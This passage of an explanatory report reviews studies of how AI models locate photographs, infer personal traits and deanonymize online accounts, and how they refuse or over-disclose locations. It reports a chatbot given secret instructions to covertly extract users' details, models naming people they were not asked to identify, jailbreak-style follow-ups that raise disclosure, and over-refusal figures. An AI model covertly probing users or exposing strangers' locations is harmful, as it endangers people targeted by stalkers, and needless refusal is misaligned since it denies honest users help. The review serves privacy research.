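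For Bellingcat, Postma and Ramalho gave each model 52 photographs that had never appeared online, a harder set than before, and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photographs within a kilometre of the true location, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Ten of 52 is 19 per cent, which is within the range of 18 to 24 per cent that Anthropic reported for its three best models. The photographs were different and Bellingcat's sample was small, but the rough agreement makes Anthropic's accuracy figures more credible.

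Bellingcat disagrees mainly about what the figures mean. Postma and Ramalho write that some models were extremely good at finding the general area, and under certain conditions faster than a person. But no model came close to finding the exact spot every time, so Postma and Ramalho conclude that a person still has to check the answer. They warn that a wrong location can lead to deaths when an army uses it to choose a target.

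The models are too unreliable for a newsroom, but they can still be dangerous when used by a stalker, because he can try one address after another. His mistakes mostly harm the strangers whose homes he turns up at.

### Is the city the limit, and is the model alone?

The premise that models usually can't locate a photograph more precisely than its city holds only for some kinds of photographs. On random Street View images, GPT-4-class models usually failed to identify even the city. They came within a kilometre of the right place for about one in six Flickr photographs, and for more than half of social-media-like images full of text. OpenAI's statement was defensible for an average picture but unreliable for the pictures that people post.

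For the leading models of 2026, the premise is still true of most ordinary photographs, but it offers very little protection. If a model has a 23.7 per cent chance of placing each photograph within a kilometre, it has about a 93 per cent chance of placing at least one of ten that precisely. This calculation treats the photographs as independent, so it overstates a stalker's chances with a real album, where a model that fails on one picture of a living room will probably fail on the others. DoxBench also suggests that homes are harder to locate than public places. But even a much lower chance per photograph would add up over an account with several hundred pictures.

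Users can draw on more than the model itself, which is even clearer now that ChatGPT's free version searches the web by itself. A test without tools, such as Anthropic's, is useful because it measures the knowledge stored in the model, but it probably understates what the same model can do in an ordinary chat.

Anthropic tested models on 6,000 photographs without search or maps, and it is still uncertain how much this understates the precision they could reach with those tools. The Google Lens experiment looks faulty, The Paper used ten photographs, and Bellingcat reports promising early results from tools it is building for AI agents but gives no figures. Anthropic could settle much of the question by running its photographs again with search and maps switched on, and reporting how many more each model places within a kilometre.

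## Identifying people, inferring traits and locating authors from text

A stalker who knows only that a woman lives in Recife has about 1.5 million people to search through. If he also knows that she is a nurse aged about thirty, the number may fall to a few thousand. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4V depends on a person's city being too little information to find them, which is harder to believe if models can supply other facts about that person.

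Models can infer personal facts from what people write and photograph. Inferring traits, locating writers, linking accounts and naming people each need a separate test, because the correct answers come from different sources and models that differ greatly on one task may perform almost equally on another.

### Traits from posts and pictures

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, income and location. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

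The researchers read the Reddit profiles, recorded the traits they could infer and rated their own certainty, but did not ask the users for the true answers. They could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, while the models saw only the comments. Of the 1,066 labels of which the researchers were at least fairly certain, GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 per cent (top-1 accuracy), and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 per cent (top-3 accuracy). The top-3 figure is inflated because about a quarter of the labels concerned sex, where three guesses can hardly miss.

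These scores measure agreement with careful human readers. They can't show that GPT-4 is better than people at inferring traits, because the human answer counts as correct by definition. They also cover only traits that a person could infer. Eight traits for 520 users make 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers were confident of about a quarter of them. GPT-4 may have guessed some of the others correctly, but the test can't measure this.

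In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues at the same university repeated the exercise with pictures. They collected pictures from Reddit, most of which show no people. One, for example, shows a student's room with a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall, which suggests that the student comes from Wisconsin. They labelled each picture by eye, with the help of web searches, and dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. GPT-4V got 77.6 per cent of the remaining 554 labels right.

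| Trait | GPT-4, from comments | GPT-4V, from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | – |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Where the person lives | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Where the picture was taken | – | 79.3% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

GPT-4V's score of 87 per cent for inferring where the person lives includes answers that gave only the right country. When Tömekçe and colleagues required the state or city wherever the label contained one, the score fell to about 58 per cent. This stricter score rose to about 65 per cent when GPT-4V could enlarge parts of the picture.

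The score for sex is suspiciously high, since fewer than a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person. The labellers presumably relied on clues such as clothes and furnishings, and a model biased in the same way would match their labels even where they were wrong. Checking the comments would catch a mistake only if the poster had mentioned their sex. Google's Gemini-Pro scored only 52.3 per cent on sex, largely because it often replied that it couldn't tell without a person in the picture, which seems reasonable.

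Both studies found that models were much faster and cheaper than human labellers. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling the Reddit profiles and estimated that models did the work 240 times faster and 100 times more cheaply. Labelling the pictures took people 40 hours, worth about $1,400, while GPT-4V needed five minutes and $12. With a model, someone can examine the posts of every member of a forum as closely as a nosy acquaintance could always examine one person's.

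Deleting the obvious details helps less than one might hope. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, organisations, dates and similar information. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 per cent, so it still got more than half right. Across the traits that the tool covers, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels but by only about 14 on those that took the most reasoning without a web search. (The hardest group of all lost less than 8 points, but its percentages fit a group of just 13 labels, in which case the loss was a single answer.)

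They also simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out each user's age, sex and home town during a friendly conversation. It got 59 per cent of these right. GPT-4 also played the users, so real people might give away more or less.

### Later tests of trait inference

Later studies differ from these two mainly in where the true answers come from. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got them from 251 volunteers, who each chose ten pictures and reported 12 of their own traits, including income, health and personality type. Its system, HolmesEye, uses one model to describe the pictures individually and compare them in groups of three, and another to draw conclusions and ask follow-up questions.

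HolmesEye improved average accuracy by 10.8 per cent over the best earlier methods, and beat human judges by 15 per cent on abstract traits such as personality. It took about 3.5 minutes to profile each person, while a human took 11.5. But Liu and colleagues had told the volunteers to choose pictures that subtly reflected their traits, so ten random pictures from the same phones would probably reveal less. They also discussed any inconsistencies with the volunteers afterwards.

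*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used programs to invent more than 500 social media users with 12 traits each, write their posts and generate matching pictures. Two language models rated other models' guesses about these traits from 0 to 100. Adding the pictures to the text raised one model's score for physical appearance from 1.3 to 33.9, and several models scored above 95 for sex. This shows that models can use clues in both text and pictures, but not how often real people leave such clues, because a program planted them.

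*InferPriv* (2026) uses a stricter definition of inference. A model sees one outgoing message and makes up to three ranked guesses about a private trait of the writer. The instructions rule out guesses that merely restate a practical request. If someone asks for a particular meal, for example, the model has to guess the religion or illness behind the request.

### Precision, recall and F1

When a model has to decide which accounts belong to the same person, it can miss true links or make false ones, so testers need separate measures for the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a collection of accounts contains eight true links. A cautious model proposes five links, of which four are right. Its precision, the share of its proposals that are right, is 4/5, or 80 per cent. Its recall, the share of true links that it found, is 4/8, or 50 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

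F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The cautious model's F1 is 0.62. Suppose a bolder model proposes 40 links, including all eight true ones. Its recall is 100 per cent, but its precision is 20 per cent and its F1 is only 0.33. A stalker who has time to check 40 links might well prefer the bolder model despite its lower F1. A police force that acted on the same list without checking it would be relying on 32 false links. A privacy test should therefore report precision and recall as well as F1.

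Anthropic used F1 to score account linkage on 200 synthetic tasks. A model wrote the WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts of imaginary people involved in protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The tested models had to work out which accounts shared an owner and sort the owners into people of interest to an investigator, their close associates and bystanders.

Claude Mythos Preview did best on both parts. The open-weight Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and the imaginary people were more careful. A typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimated that an analyst would need 2.5 hours just to read that much, while Mythos Preview finished the task in about 11 minutes. Anthropic warns that the posts are repetitive and unnatural. The test is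 therefore better evidence of which models are ahead than of how many real accounts they could link.

### Naming the person behind an account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify the person behind an online account. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who each person was. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses, but left in details such as institutions and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the summary.

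The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These add up to 337, so the reported results leave out one of the 338 users.) Precision was 226 out of 251, or 90 per cent, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67 per cent, for an F1 score of 0.77. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The people in this test had openly attached their names to their accounts, so they had little reason to hide where they worked or studied. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The 67 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone trying to stay anonymous.

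A smaller test came closer to that situation. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and named 11. Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct, but with no answer key, they could only check how well each candidate fitted the transcript. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a similar attack on all 1,250 interviews in the wider collection, most of them with people in other kinds of work. The resulting benchmark includes only cases with verifiable evidence and has 53 transcripts, about 4 per cent of the total. Scientists are probably easier to name than most people because they publish their work.

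Lermen and colleagues also reversed the search, starting with a named person and looking for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model summarised each person, and a program converted the summaries into lists of numbers so that similar summaries lay close together. For each profile, one model picked the most likely match from the 100 nearest accounts, and a stronger model checked the match and rated its confidence. An attacker who accepts only the most confident matches gains precision but loses recall.

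At 99 per cent precision, the full method found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. The nearest-match search alone found 4.4 per cent, and an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

The models' training data may have included text about some of these people, including the public profiles that contained the links. Lermen and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains the results, because recall at 99 per cent precision was only 36 per cent when the checking model reasoned less. This is decent evidence that reasoning helped, but memorisation may also have contributed.

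Everyone in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. In real life, many people have no account on the forum in question, and any match for them is false. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. Of those people, the attacker matches a share *T* correctly and a share *M* wrongly. *F* is the share of people without an account whom the attacker wrongly matches to one. Suppose *T* is 45 per cent and *M* and *F* are each 0.5 per cent. Precision is then 99 per cent if everyone has an account, but 47 per cent if only one person in a hundred does.

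In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two, with a one-year gap, and tried to match the halves. They report that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack would find at least 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. That would require *F* to be about one in a million, but they had only about 5,000 users without a match. They must have seen no false matches among those users at the chosen threshold, which is compatible with a true *F* of up to about 0.06 per cent. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5 per cent.

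*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbot users. It considers a company that receives prompts without names and compares them with older conversations whose authors it knows. The attack linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 per cent of users in one dataset and about 10 per cent in another. These results allow a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent, which is far too high for picking one author out of thousands.

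### Finding a home from a week of tweets

Anthropic also tested whether models could work out where people live from what they write. It gave each model one week of posts from each of 1,697 users, taken from a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010. The models could search the web. The team defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they had sent the most messages, which for some people could be an office or a college.

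When locating authors from their tweets, Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20.1 km, followed by Mythos 5 at 20.9 km and Opus 5 at 21.7 km. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 had median errors of 26.4 km and about 31 km, and Sonnet 5's was also about 31 km. Always guessing New York City gave a median error of 727 km. Sonnet 5's median error was ten times that of Mythos Preview on photographs, but only about one and a half times as large on tweets. A developer who tested only photographs might wrongly conclude that Sonnet 5 posed little risk to people's location privacy.

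Very close guesses were much rarer than with photographs. For 135 users, or 8 per cent, at least one of the six models guessed within a kilometre of home, so no single model can have exceeded 8 per cent. Mythos Preview alone placed 23.7 per cent of the photographs that closely. People's tweets often reveal which metropolitan area they live in, but seldom which neighbourhood.

Of the 135 users, 95 had mentioned something like a dormitory, a named venue or a street. Another 17 revealed their location through clues such as slang, local events, transport lines and sports teams. Anthropic judged that the model had located the other 23 mostly by luck, naming the middle of a city when the user happened to live nearby. Without those 23, the share is 6.6 per cent.

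Anthropic tested for memorisation by giving the models only the pseudonyms of 185 other users. The median errors were 800 to 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York for this group. A monitor also blocked any web search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post. This stopped the models from finding the dataset online, but it probably also lowered their scores, since a real stalker could paste a whole tweet into a search engine. Anthropic expects models with unrestricted search and several rounds of research to locate users more accurately.

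The models were asked only to find users' homes, but they often tried to do this by identifying the users by name. One user had written a memorial post for a grandmother that included her surname. Both Mythos models searched for the surname in public or genealogical records and found the family's metropolitan area, but their final guesses were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

### When weak clues combine

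Suppose the woman in the Recife flat posts the view from her window under a pseudonym, and a model places it within a kilometre. In another post, she complains about a night shift on the ward just before her thirtieth birthday, so the model infers that she is a nurse of about thirty. It then links the account to a second one, where she mentions that she trained in another state and sings in a choir. In the invented numbers below, one resident in 600 is a female nurse of about thirty, and the details from the second account fit one in 50 of those nurses.

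| What the stalker knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| The city | 1,500,000 |
| The city and the post | 2,500 |
| The photograph's location, within 1 km | 31,000 |
| The photograph's location and the post | 52 |
| The photograph's location, the post and the linked account | 1 |

Separate tests would show that a model had placed a photograph within a kilometre of its true location, inferred a few traits correctly and made one correct link, but not that a stalker could now combine these results to find the victim.

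The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If the flat is next to a hospital, nurses might be five times as common there as in the rest of the city, and about five women would still fit. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of the three steps is right 80 per cent of the time, all three are right only 51 per cent of the time. But one clue can expose a mistake in reading another. If the model first places the photograph in Fortaleza, a post about a bus route in Recife should prompt a second check of that location.

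Experiments confirm that a little more information can make people much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in one film forum with their posts in others. At 90 per cent precision, they correctly matched 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave GPT-5 a few film ratings, deliberately made slightly inaccurate, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers they came from. It chose correctly 79.2 per cent of the time with two ratings and 94.8 per cent with four. With two ratings, GPT-5 did better than an older method designed for this task, which was correct 56 to 60 per cent of the time, but Claude 4.5 did worse, at 53 per cent.

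A model may identify someone even when the user doesn't ask for a name. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of small tables in which exactly one person appeared twice, and asked an ordinary business question about the data. Claude 4.5 picked out that person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of clue, while GPT-5 did so in at most 25 per cent.

Better reasoning may add more to the privacy risk than better visual perception does. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 vision-language models on recognising private details and linking them across pictures and text, identifies reasoning as the main source of the risk. If that is right, a new model could be more dangerous to the woman in Recife than an old one, even if it located her photograph no more precisely.

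Ko and colleagues also tried real, open-ended material. They gave a Gemini agent with web access 40 old search histories from the internet company AOL, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests recurred in them. The agent produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate. They then gave it 30 ChatGPT conversations without names, email addresses or file paths. In one case, a rough location and an employer narrowed the search to a broad group of people, and a job and research topic narrowed it to a specialism. Hints about publications left a few candidates, and the dates of career events identified the person. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations had too few clues to narrow the search beyond a broad group.

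## What models decline to reveal

A model that can locate a photograph may still decline, as GPT-4o often did with the Californian photographs in DoxBench. The table shows how the result depends on both whether a model can identify the street in a photograph and whether it declines to name it when a stranger asks.

| | Willing to answer | Unwilling to answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to find the street** | Names the right street | Declines, but might name the street if asked differently |
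| **Unable to find the street** | Names the wrong street, or only the city | Declines, and could not have helped anyway |

A model scores well on close guesses only if it can locate photographs precisely and does so when asked. A tester therefore can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks the ability or declines to use it. A refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because a model could refuse every question about Recife whether it can recognise all of the city's streets or none of them. OpenAI's 98 per cent refusal rate for faces was ambiguous in the same way.

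Bellingcat's scoring in 2025 did not distinguish a model that recognised a street but withheld the location from one that could not identify it and offered no guess. GIJN explains that a score of 0 out of 10 meant that the model had made no attempt to identify the location, but gives no count of refusals. In Bellingcat's October 2026 round, the few refusals that Postma and Ramalho reported came from GeoSeer and a Mistral model, so the leading general models apparently answered almost every time.

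### Why a flat ban fits badly

A model trained to refuse every request for a location would refuse to help a traveller who likes the beach in a friend's picture and a journalist checking where a photograph of a flood was taken, as well as a stalker who asks in the same words.

Journalists may lose less than one would expect when a model declines to locate a photograph. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked seven chatbots to check ten photojournalists' pictures. It warns that such tools are often wrong during protests, conflicts and natural disasters, when accuracy matters most. However, a reporter who checks the answers can still use a model that is right only some of the time.

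A narrower ban, such as refusing whenever a person is visible, also blocks harmless answers. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, give the example of a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas. Refusing to name the place because someone is standing in front of the tower protects nobody, since the tower is unmistakable.

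### Three hard cases

Yang and colleagues start instead from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but not the patient's employer. Judging a case means asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it was shared. For a photograph, the sender is the person who posted it, the recipient is whoever asks the model, and the information concerns everyone in the picture.

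A woman who shares a holiday picture of herself in front of a famous tower has chosen to show where she is, so naming the tower fits what she meant to share. The case is harder if a stranger is sitting at a café table behind her, because he didn't choose to share anything.

A father posts a picture of his daughter outside her school on her first day, for relatives who already know where she goes. A stranger who identifies the school, perhaps from the crest on her uniform, learns where to find her every weekday. The father may not have noticed the crest, and the child can't meaningfully consent. Under Yang and colleagues' guidelines, a model should normally withhold the location of such a picture. The guidelines cite American law on children's online privacy, which treats a child's precise location as personal information.

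The location of a protest photograph can show which protest the people in it attended, and so what they believe. The guidelines again favour withholding the location. Yang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a protest at the Ukrainian parliament, but the location of a demonstration outside a parliament is usually in the news. Withholding seems much more important for a small meeting in a country that arrests people for attending.

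Locating photographs with the same precision can therefore reveal very different things about a person. *Not Where You Think* (2026), which tests location privacy on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs, makes a similar distinction. Pictures of nature may reveal places someone has visited, urban pictures may reveal routines, and residential pictures may reveal the neighbourhood where someone lives.

### Letting the owner set the limit

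In an early study of this problem, *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a second model, acting as a moderator, could enforce a limit on location detail chosen by the photograph's owner or a platform's administrator. They left the choice to people because owners could want different limits for photographs that look identical. A travel influencer may want followers to find the exact spot, while a private person who takes pictures near home may accept revealing only the city or country.

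When Mendes and colleagues prompted GPT-4V to narrow down locations in stages, it placed 23.9 per cent of the old IM2GPS photographs within a kilometre of where they were taken. Annotators then questioned it about the 1,000 social-media-like pictures in GPTGeoChat. After each of its 4,072 replies, they recorded whether the conversation had revealed the country, city, neighbourhood, exact place name or coordinates. They noticed that GPT-4V sometimes gave location details that nobody had asked for.

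Two annotators labelled how much GPT-4V had revealed in 100 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The owner's setting determined how much GPT-4V should have revealed, so nobody had to judge that.

The moderator had to flag every reply that gave new information at or beyond the limit. It leaked a location if the conversation still revealed protected detail after the flagged replies were removed, and wrongly withheld one if their removal left none of the coarser information that the owner allowed. GPT-4V, used as the moderator, had an F1 score of about 0.8 at the levels of country, city and neighbourhood. It wrongly withheld locations more often than it leaked them, whereas the open model LLaVA-13B leaked more often. Moderators that the researchers had trained for the task balanced the two errors better,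 and beat GPT-4V by 10 to 15 per cent at protecting the names of exact places.

Some leaks remained even with a good moderator. Mendes and colleagues set the limit so that only the country could be revealed, removed the replies that GPT-4V flagged and gave the remaining location details to a geocoder. The geocoder still placed 2 per cent of the pictures within 5 km of their true location, which would be 20,000 pictures on a platform with a million such pictures.

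The larger problem is that somebody has to set the limit on what a model reveals. If a stalker saves a woman's picture and uploads it to a chatbot, the file contains no record of how much she is willing to reveal about her location.

### Judging the right level from the picture

Yang and colleagues wanted models to judge from the picture alone how precise a location to give. They collected 1,200 photographs, most of them from Flickr, and had annotators answer six questions about each, such as how recognisable the place was, whether the photographer meant to show it and whether any faces were visible. The annotators then chose whether a model should withhold the location, give the country or city, or give the exact place.

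After a training phase, two people labelled 200 of the photographs. Their agreement on the level of detail, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.83, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers settled disagreements on 39 photographs. The annotators were following detailed written rules about homes, children and protests, so their good agreement shows that trained people can apply the rules consistently. It is much weaker evidence about whether the public would accept them. Yang and colleagues suggest that future research study how such norms vary between cultures.

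They then asked models where each photograph was taken. The over-disclosure rate is the share of answers more precise than the annotators' level, and the under-disclosure rate is the share less precise, including needless refusals. The last two rows show what a model would score if it always refused or always named an exact place. These scores are calculated from the labels of the 1,198 photographs still available to a later team. Annotators had labelled 485 of them for withholding the location, 240 for giving the country or city and 473 for giving the exact place.

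| Model | Over-disclosure | Under-disclosure | Right level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 8.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0% | 9.6% | 46.3% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| Always refuse | 0% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Always name an exact place | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% |

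The best model, o3, scored only about nine percentage points higher than a model that always refuses. GPT-5 gave at least the country for 83.5 per cent of the photographs whose location the annotators wanted withheld. These results are striking because the prompt explicitly told the models to choose the most appropriate level of detail to disclose. It also described them as experts in locating images, which may have encouraged them to demonstrate that skill.

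The over-disclosure rate probably overstates how much the models revealed, because Yang and colleagues measured how precise a location each answer gave, whether or not it was correct. GPT-5 placed only 28.7 per cent of all the photographs within a kilometre, so many of the exact places it named must have been wrong.

A model may also under-disclose because it doesn't recognise a place and can name only the country, rather than because it is withholding detail. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is why GPT-4.1 mini over-disclosed less than the larger GPT-4.1. If so, its apparent restraint would disappear once it could recognise more places.

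Claude Sonnet 4 placed only 10.1 per cent of the photographs within a kilometre, compared with 24.5 per cent for GPT-4o, but Yang and colleagues counted each refusal as the largest possible error. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it could locate photographs if it did not refuse.

Models became more careful when a face was visible, but by much less than the annotators did. Of the eight proprietary models, all but Claude Sonnet 4 did better when choosing a level from a list than when answering freely, while all six open models did worse. GPT-5 chose the right level 64.7 per cent of the time from the list and 45.3 per cent when answering freely. Yang and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that some models can make these judgements when given choices and guidelines but fail to apply them in conversation. However, the list came with a summary of the annotators' rules and the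 six preparatory questions. Without them, GPT-5's score fell to 49.0 per cent, so most of its gap seems to come from the extra guidance.

### Steering models towards the right level

If models mainly lack the rules, a developer could add them to the model's instructions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on four small open models in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. They used Yang and colleagues' photographs and labels, so their results depend on the same annotators' judgement, with the same agreement of 0.83.

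The written policy reduced over-disclosure and increased under-disclosure in all four models. Llama 3.2 11B's over-disclosure rate fell from 40.7 to 23.9 per cent, but its under-disclosure rate rose from 20.6 to 40.7 per cent, so it disclosed less without getting better at identifying which photographs needed caution.

Chen and colleagues found a more selective method that uses a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent a picture and a question while the model processes them. A simple formula applied to these numbers before the model had produced a word matched the annotators' level for 54 to 59 per cent of photographs, compared with 28 to 47 per cent for the models' actual answers.

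Their system first computes a score for each new photograph:

*u* = (**h** − **h̄**) · **a**

Here **h** is the hidden state for the photograph and question, **h̄** is the average hidden state over the examples used to build the system, and **a** is the direction in which hidden states tend to shift as the appropriate answer moves from naming the exact place to withholding the location. A high score means the model should withhold the location, a middle score means it should give the country or city, and a low score means it may name the exact place.

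The system then adjusts the model's hidden states as the model writes its answer. To make the answer vaguer, the system adds a multiple of the average difference between the hidden states when the model withholds a location and when it gives a country or city. To make the answer more precise, the system adds a similar difference that points toward exact places. If the score is in the middle, the system leaves the states unchanged.

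| Model | Over / under, unchanged | Over / under, written policy | Over / under, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 23.0% / 37.0% | 18.1% / 42.4% | 16.9% / 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 43.6% / 9.1% | 41.7% / 9.5% | 30.7% / 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40.7% / 20.6% | 23.9% / 40.7% | 28.0% / 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 26.2% / 40.8% | 17.4% / 45.0% | 18.8% / 27.1% |

Steering reduced both kinds of error in three of the four models, which the written policy never did. But the steered models still chose the wrong level for more than 40 per cent of the 243 test photographs. Two of them, Qwen3.5 and Llama, revealed a location for over half of the photographs where they should have withheld it. Ordinary extra training worked better for those two.

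Chen and colleagues also tried steering on DoxBench, which has many more pictures of homes. They decided that models should withhold the location of homes, give at most the city for pictures of people in public places, and name the exact place for harmless pictures without people. Steering raised the share of answers at the right level from 14–35 per cent to 30–44 per cent, depending on the model. But the right response to 65 of the 101 test photographs was to withhold the location, so a model that refused every request would have scored 64 per cent, higher than any of the steered models.

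Only someone who runs the model can steer it. A company can therefore steer the chatbot it offers, but a stalker who downloads an open model can run it without steering.

### When the user keeps asking

Refusals can weaken when a user is persistent or hostile. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test with follow-up questions, over-disclosure rose in all nine models. o3's rate went from 38.9 to 60.4 per cent, about what a model would score if it always named an exact place. Prompts designed to defeat the safeguards raised over-disclosure in six of the nine models and lowered it in the other three, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Those three models may have recognised the attempt.

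A refusal rate based on single questions is a poor measure of what a determined user could get. A stalker will ask again, but so will an honest user who wants a better answer, so persistence doesn't prove bad intent. Testers should report refusal rates for both the first request and whole conversations.

### The cost to honest users

One objection to coarse answers is that most people who ask about a location have a good reason. A blind woman who photographs a street to find out where she is gets no help from a model that answers "Brazil". Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often models reveal too little. Annotators thought some location was appropriate for 59.5 per cent of the photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too little on 39.2 per cent of the whole set. It therefore gave less than it should have on about two-thirds of the photographs where an answer was acceptable.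 For GPT-5, the share was about 12 per cent.

A common proposal is to vary the detail with context, so that a model names a landmark but withholds the location of a home. This would clearly be better than giving everyone the same coarse answer. But the labels in these studies depend only on the picture, while contextual integrity also depends on who receives the information, so the blind woman and the stalker would get the same answer about the same street. A single photograph doesn't show who is asking, though the conversation may contain hints about the user's purpose, and a developer can also look for suspicious patterns across an account.

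A picture may not show that it needs protection. The photograph from the flat in Recife has no people in it, and the view fills the frame. Yang and colleagues' guidelines treat both as signs that disclosure is fairly safe, but they also advise withholding locations in residential areas, so a careful annotator could decide either way. Revealing this location is dangerous because the photographer lives there, and nothing in the picture proves that.

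Context can also include what the question requires. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) tests whether a system can send an online model only the parts of a picture needed to answer a question. If the woman in Recife asks what kind of palm is growing outside, the system could hide the telephone number on the bakery's awning. This would keep her from giving the company that runs the model more information than she intended. It would not protect her from a stalker who asks where the picture was taken, because the model needs the location clues to answer that question.

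People who don't want to rely on a model refusing to locate a photograph can edit it before posting it. *GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the details that reveal a location and replaces them with plausible alternatives. In the paper's tests, six leading models located almost none of the edited photographs to within a kilometre. The woman in Recife could use such a tool on her next picture, but it would not protect the ones she has already posted or those her friends post of her.

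## What the capability adds to existing means of finding people

OpenAI's reassurance about GPT-4V relies on a city being too large an area in which to find someone. The customary threshold for a correct city is 25 km. A circle with that radius covers about 1,963 square kilometres and, at 5,000 people per square kilometre, holds some 9.8 million people. At the same density, a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres and holds some 15,700. These are rough figures for an imaginary inland city. Much of the larger circle around Recife, for example, is ocean, and the city's metropolitan area has only about four million people.

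Narrowing a person's location from within 25 km to within 1 km cuts the number of candidates by a factor of 625. Any fact that is true of only one resident in 625 does the same, and a first name combined with a broad occupation could easily be that rare. A stalker who knows someone's first name, occupation and city has therefore narrowed the search about as much as a stranger who knows only the neighbourhood.

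| What the searcher also knows | People who fit, within 25 km | People who fit, within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,800,000 | 15,700 |
| A second estimate of the same home | 3,800,000 | 6,100 |
| A first name that one person in 200 has | 49,000 | 79 |
| A workplace with 400 employees | 400 | A few |
| A full name that one person in 100,000 has | 98 | Probably only her |

The second estimate might come from another photograph taken at the same window. If both estimates are right to within a radius *r* and their centres are a distance *d* apart, the home must lie where the two circles overlap. The area of the overlap is:

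*A* = 2*r*² · arccos(*d*/2*r*) − (*d*/2) · √(4*r*² − *d*²)

In the table, the centres are assumed to be one radius apart, so the overlap is 39 per cent of the original circle. A second photograph therefore narrows the area much less than a name does, unless it shows something new, such as the front of the building. If either estimate is wrong, the overlap will probably exclude the right address.

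The table gives numbers of people, but a stalker needs a place where he can find a particular person. A full name helps if he can get a list that links names to addresses, such as a leaked customer database. A precise location helps if he is willing to walk around and compare buildings with the photograph. If he knows where the person works, he may not need a home address, because he can wait outside at the end of a shift.

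### When the city is enough

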